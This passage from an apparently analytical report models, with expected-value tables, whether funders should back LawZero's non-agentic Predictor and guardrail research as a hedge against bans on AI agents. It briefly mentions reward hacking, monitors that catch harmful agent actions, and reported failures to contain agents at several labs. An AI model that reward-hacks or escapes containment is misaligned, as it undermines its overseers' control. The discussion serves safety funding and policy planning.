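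The research may also draw people away from making agents safe. Suppose ten researchers move to LawZero from company safety teams, where each would have contributed 0.2 units. If the project brings 1 unit without restrictions, the net loss is 1 unit. Bengio urged employees who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies in his October open letter, and he told CBS News that even the safety staff there contribute, in some ways, to a dangerous race. If he is right, their departure does little harm or even helps. But if agents stay in use and their makers remain responsible for them, losing those staff could be the research's most harmful side effect.

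A funder can take fewer researchers away from other AI safety work by paying for computing and trials, or by hiring statisticians and mathematicians who would not otherwise work on AI safety. Hiring another senior researcher away from a company's alignment team is harder to justify unless the funder shares Bengio's view of the companies.

### Which outputs are useful in which worlds

Most of the research's outputs would have some use whether or not governments stop people from using agents. Guardrails are most useful while agents are widely used, and predictors when people can no longer use them.

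| Output | Where it is useful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | All worlds | Checks agents where they are legal; elsewhere, warns people who approve an assistant's proposals |
| Training method that reduces reward hacking | All worlds | Companies also train chat models with rewards |
| Predictor for science and forecasting | All worlds | Can judge an agent's suggestions or replace some of them |
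| Experiments comparing small Predictors with ordinary models | All worlds | Show developers and funders whether the method works |
| Plans and staff training for replacing agents with a predictor | Only under restrictions | Users who can keep their agents have no reason to switch |
| Reserved computing for a rapid expansion after a ban | Only under restrictions | Has no purpose until a trigger occurs |
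| Autonomous agents built around the Predictor | Only without restrictions | A ban on autonomous agents would cover them |

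## A worked estimate and how it guides funding

With plausible inputs, about five-sixths of the expected value of non-agentic research comes from scenarios where governments restrict agents. If the research is also fairly useful when agents are unrestricted, that share falls to about half. The inputs are illustrative round numbers that roughly fit the evidence, and a funder with better numbers should use those instead.

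### The three-world estimate

The calculation applies the earlier formula to three possible worlds over the next ten years. For each kind of restriction, the funder multiplies together the restriction's probability, the chance a predictor would be lawful under it, the years of use the research gains, and the predictor's yearly benefit over the fallback. For the world without restrictions, the funder multiplies that world's probability by the research's total benefit.

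| World | Probability | Chance of being lawful | Years gained | Yearly benefit over the fallback | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad restriction | 0.10 | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 1.50 |
| Partial restriction | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 |
| No restriction | 0.45 | | | (total benefit of 1) | 0.45 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 2.76 |

The two restricted worlds give a hedging value of 2.31, so the hedge share is 2.31 / 2.76, or 84%.

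The 0.10 for a broad restriction is higher than the earlier estimate of 0.07, and the 0.5 for lawfulness is lower than the earlier 0.685. The differences almost cancel, because both the new and the earlier estimates multiply to about 0.05.

In the earlier example, the chance of a partial restriction that moves people to a question-answering system was 10% for one area of work. If six such areas were independent, the chance of a restriction in at least one would be 47%, close to the 0.45 used here. Milder rules that would let people keep their agents belong in the "no restriction" row.

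The three-year gain comes from the earlier schedule for a new model and holds only if the restriction lasts at least four years. If half of all broad restrictions lasted only two years, the average gain would be two years and the value in the first row would fall from 1.50 to 1.00.

The estimate is slightly too low in one respect, because the second row counts only the predictor. Under a partial restriction, most agents would still be running, and guardrails would still be useful for them.

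| Input | Evidence that would change it most | Section with the details |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a broad restriction | Binding orders that cover several companies' models and last | How likely a broad restriction is |
| Probability of a partial restriction | Rules that require approval of every step | Limits on agents by sector and by type of action |
| Chance of being lawful | Whether bills define their target by autonomy or by capability | Which restrictions would also stop non-agentic AI |
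| Years gained | A trained Predictor with published results | How long non-agentic systems take to become usable |
| Yearly benefit over the fallback | Trials against the best chat models | Systems that could do agents' work without autonomy |
| Total benefit without restrictions | Tests of the guardrail on harmful actions that other monitors miss | What the research is worth if agents are never restricted |

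### Why a lower hedge share can be good or bad news

| Change | Broad | Partial | None | Total | Hedge share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 2.76 | 84% |
| Benefit without restrictions rises to 5 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 2.25 | 4.56 | 51% |
| Same, and chance of being lawful under a broad restriction falls to 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 2.25 | 3.66 | 39% |
| Original inputs, but probability of a broad restriction is 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 1.64 | 68% |
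| Original inputs, but probability of a broad restriction is 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 4.16 | 92% |

Suppose tests show that the guardrail catches many harmful actions that other monitors miss, and the funder raises the benefit without restrictions from 1 to 5. The total rises from 2.76 to 4.56. Suppose Congress then drafts a ban that defines its target by capability, and the funder lowers the chance that a predictor would be lawful from 0.5 to 0.2. The total drops to 3.66. The hedge share falls both times, from 84% to 51% and then to 39%, even though the first change makes the research more valuable.

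The funder should therefore compare the total, not the hedge share, with what the same money would bring elsewhere.

Raising the probability of a broad restriction from 0.02 to 0.20 increases the total by about 2.5 units. Funders can't find out through grants whether governments will ban agents in 2031, but they can pay for a guardrail test next year, and its result could change the total by nearly as much.

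### Three funders

The table shows how much three funders would each gain from particular improvements. One funder expects broad restrictions, another expects only sector limits, and the third expects no restrictions. Only the probabilities differ from the original inputs. The last row counts guardrails under partial restrictions as well as in the unrestricted world.

| | Expects broad restrictions | Expects sector limits | Expects none |
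|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of broad, partial and no restriction | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Value of the research | 6.88 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| One more year of use under a broad restriction | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One more year of use under a partial restriction | 0.63 | 1.44 | 0 |
| One more unit of benefit from guardrails | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A funder who expects broad restrictions should care most about having a predictor ready. If the restrictions seem likely within about two years, the priority is deployable tools, such as an adapted model that hospitals have already tested. If they seem likely to come later and last for many years, long-term theory and a model trained from scratch become more attractive, with the spending staged as described earlier.

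This funder should also pay for work that would keep a predictor legal. Raising the chance that it stays legal under a broad restriction by 10 percentage points would add 1.2 units. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that after a severe incident many legislators new to the subject would write AI law, and that "ban superintelligence" would be the slogan. He wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. Such a draft could exempt systems that only return answers. The exemption might find some support in Germany, whose digital minister, in a statement released by LawZero, described Scientist AI as an alternative to potentially uncontrollable agents.

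This funder still needs to compare non-agentic research with other ways to prepare for a restriction. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing technology that would let countries verify an AI agreement when they do not trust each other. If a ban would fail without verification, that work could be worth more than a better predictor.

For the funder who expects only sector limits, the best projects are guardrails and deployable tools for one regulated field. Long-term theory would add little, because partial rules are easy to reverse and an adapted model would usually be good enough. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. A Predictor could forecast what the patch might break before an engineer approves it. The funder should compare the Predictor with cheaper ways of satisfying the same rule, such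 as fixed limits in software or better training for the people who approve an agent's actions. The fairest comparison would be to try them all in the same hospital or bank.

The third funder has respectable reasons to expect no restriction. *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, published by Faster, Please!, lists several, including the slow progress of social media regulation, AI's economic promise, polarization in Washington and competition with China. But as its headline suggests, a slowdown might still happen, so a sceptic should probably enter a small probability instead of zero.

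Someone with this outlook should prefer guardrails and training methods that reduce cheating, and ignore projects such as reserving computing for use after a ban. Fist and colleagues apply a similar test to policy, asking whether a measure has low costs or clear benefits even if the risk it addresses proves unlikely. Whether the research passes depends almost entirely on whether its total benefit is closer to 1 or 5. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, calls Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring leading models. The funder should ask for a direct comparison between Scientist AI and the monitors companies already run, using the same amount of computing.

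### What else the money could do

Funders have no published ranking that shows how non-agentic research compares with other AI safety work. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes one person's attempt, over about 20 hours, to estimate what extra donations to safety nonprofits would achieve. That person could not evaluate all of the more than 50 organizations, and expected that 100 hours would have led to quite different conclusions.

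Non-agentic research is no longer obviously short of money compared with other safety work. Canada and Germany have committed a little over US$200 million to LawZero, which will presumably spend it over several years. That is more than half of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, committed to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, according to Manifund. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, is funded by a $36 million grant.

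The 2.76 units are for a whole research programme, so they can't be compared with the cost of a single grant. The earlier $10 million grant, which gained a tenth of a year, would add only 0.05 units (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 10) to the first row, compared with 1.50 for the whole programme. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* applies this reasoning to a grant for the Foresight Institute's AI centres in San Francisco and Berlin. Researchers there will produce work with or without the grant, so FutureSearch counts only what the extra money would add.

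### Reviewing the estimate

The funder should first define exactly what counts as each kind of restriction. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* is a useful model because it excluded laws that merely defined AI, funded research or set up committees to study it. The final forecast was 1%, and Congress passed no qualifying law before 2026. Without such a definition, a funder who wants to keep a project going can find a new law that seems to justify it.

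Each event below should then lead to a change in particular inputs.

| Event | Inputs to raise | Inputs to lower |
|---|---|---|
| A government suspends leading models from two or more companies for over 30 days | Probability of a broad restriction | Chance of being lawful, if the order covers whole models |
| The United States and China begin formal talks on binding limits | Probability of a broad restriction | None |
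| Regulators let agents work with less checking, as Utah plans to | Probability of no restriction | Probability of a partial restriction |
| A bill exempts systems that only return answers | Chance of being lawful | None |
| A small Predictor beats an ordinary model of the same size on unpublished questions | Years gained, yearly benefit, benefit without restrictions | None |
| Chat models become much better at estimating probabilities | None | Yearly benefit over the fallback |
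| LawZero moves staff from the Predictor to agents | Perhaps benefit without restrictions | Years gained |
| Another funder pays for the same work | None | Years gained by the next grant |

Checking the inputs every three months is often enough in quiet periods. The funder should also review them within two weeks of a major event, because opinion can change quickly. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi quotes the analyst David Shor's finding that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week after the Hugging Face breach as in the whole previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, so a jump in attention is a reason to review the inputs but may not justify changing them much.

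PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to agree on red lines for advanced AI before the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027. These countries could admit only companies that test their models before release and accept independent audits. If the proposal gained support, a funder would have to consider restrictions that start outside the United States and China.

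The funder should rebuild the whole estimate once a year and discard old forecasts. For example, a 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance that the government would gain a formal veto over the deployment of advanced AI before 2028, but that figure predates the June suspension and the bills of summer 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that could help with routine checks. It shows the median forecast of four leading AI models for catastrophes and smaller incidents, and the institute updates it regularly. In September, the median forecast was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The dashboard mainly tracks harm, so a funder would still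 have to judge how governments would respond.

A funder should stop when the next grant is worth less than the best alternative, even if the estimate uses inputs that favour the research. The end of 2028 would be a good time to decide. If small Predictors still do no better than ordinary models of the same size, the funder might halve the benefit in all three worlds, which lowers the total from 2.76 to 1.38. That failure would weaken both the predictor and the guardrail, so a low hedge share would offer no protection.

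A happier reason to stop funding LawZero would be that other companies' models had become safe. One of LawZero's leaders told Patriquin that the team would open champagne if those models became so safe that its own product was only 10% better and nobody bought it. A funder should agree on that condition with LawZero beforehand, since an organization with several hundred staff may find that outcome harder to welcome. A low cap on training compute would be a reason to stop only part of the funding, dropping the model trained from scratch but still paying for the guardrail.

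### Mistakes that change the answer

The most likely mistake after an incident is to change only one input. Suppose agents cause a disaster and the funder raises the probability of a broad restriction from 0.10 to 0.40, which raises the first row of the estimate from 1.5 to 6.0. A frightened government may also write a blunter law, lowering the chance that a predictor is lawful from 0.5 to 0.2. The law may come before the predictor is nearly ready, so that the research gains one year instead of three. With these changes, the estimate is 0.40 × 0.2 × 1 × 10 = 0.8, about half its value before the disaster. Even if distrust of chat models doubled the predictor's yearly benefit, the estimate would be 1.6, close to the original 1.5.

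A funder can prepare for this by describing a few complete scenarios, giving each its own inputs, and averaging the results. This is worth doing now because forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute imply roughly a one-in-six chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2031.

Related incidents can also lead a funder to count the same evidence several times. The legal research group LawAI notes that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed a serious failure to contain agents within weeks of those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A funder should make one careful revision to the probability of a restriction in response to all four incidents, rather than raising it separately for each.

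AI forecasters could help with scenarios, because ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when researchers tested it about a year ago. Human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, during the year. A funder should therefore be wary of forecasts that assume slow progress, including forecasts of how soon chat models will match a predictor.

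Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate. A funder might ask how likely a ban on agents would be if LawZero finished its predictor. The probability could be high because a disaster would lead governments both to ban agents and to pay for the predictor, even if finishing the predictor did nothing to make a ban more likely.

A precise-looking estimate can hide how little anyone knows. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people give too much authority to numbers that may be only guesses. It criticizes forecasts of human extinction but supports quantitative forecasting in general. Restrictions are easier to forecast because governments have already imposed some, but the yearly benefit of a predictor that nobody has trained is still a guess. A funder who reports a total of 2.76 should add that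 changing only the political assumptions could put it anywhere from 1.6 to 4.2.

Finally, a funder may forget that a ban could shrink its own budget. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that donors such as Jaan Tallinn have much of their wealth tied to AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* lists Tallinn among LawZero's backers. If the 120 units set aside to expand the standing team were in AI shares and a ban cut their value by 80%, only 24 units would be left. The funder should keep that money in assets that would hold their value under a ban.
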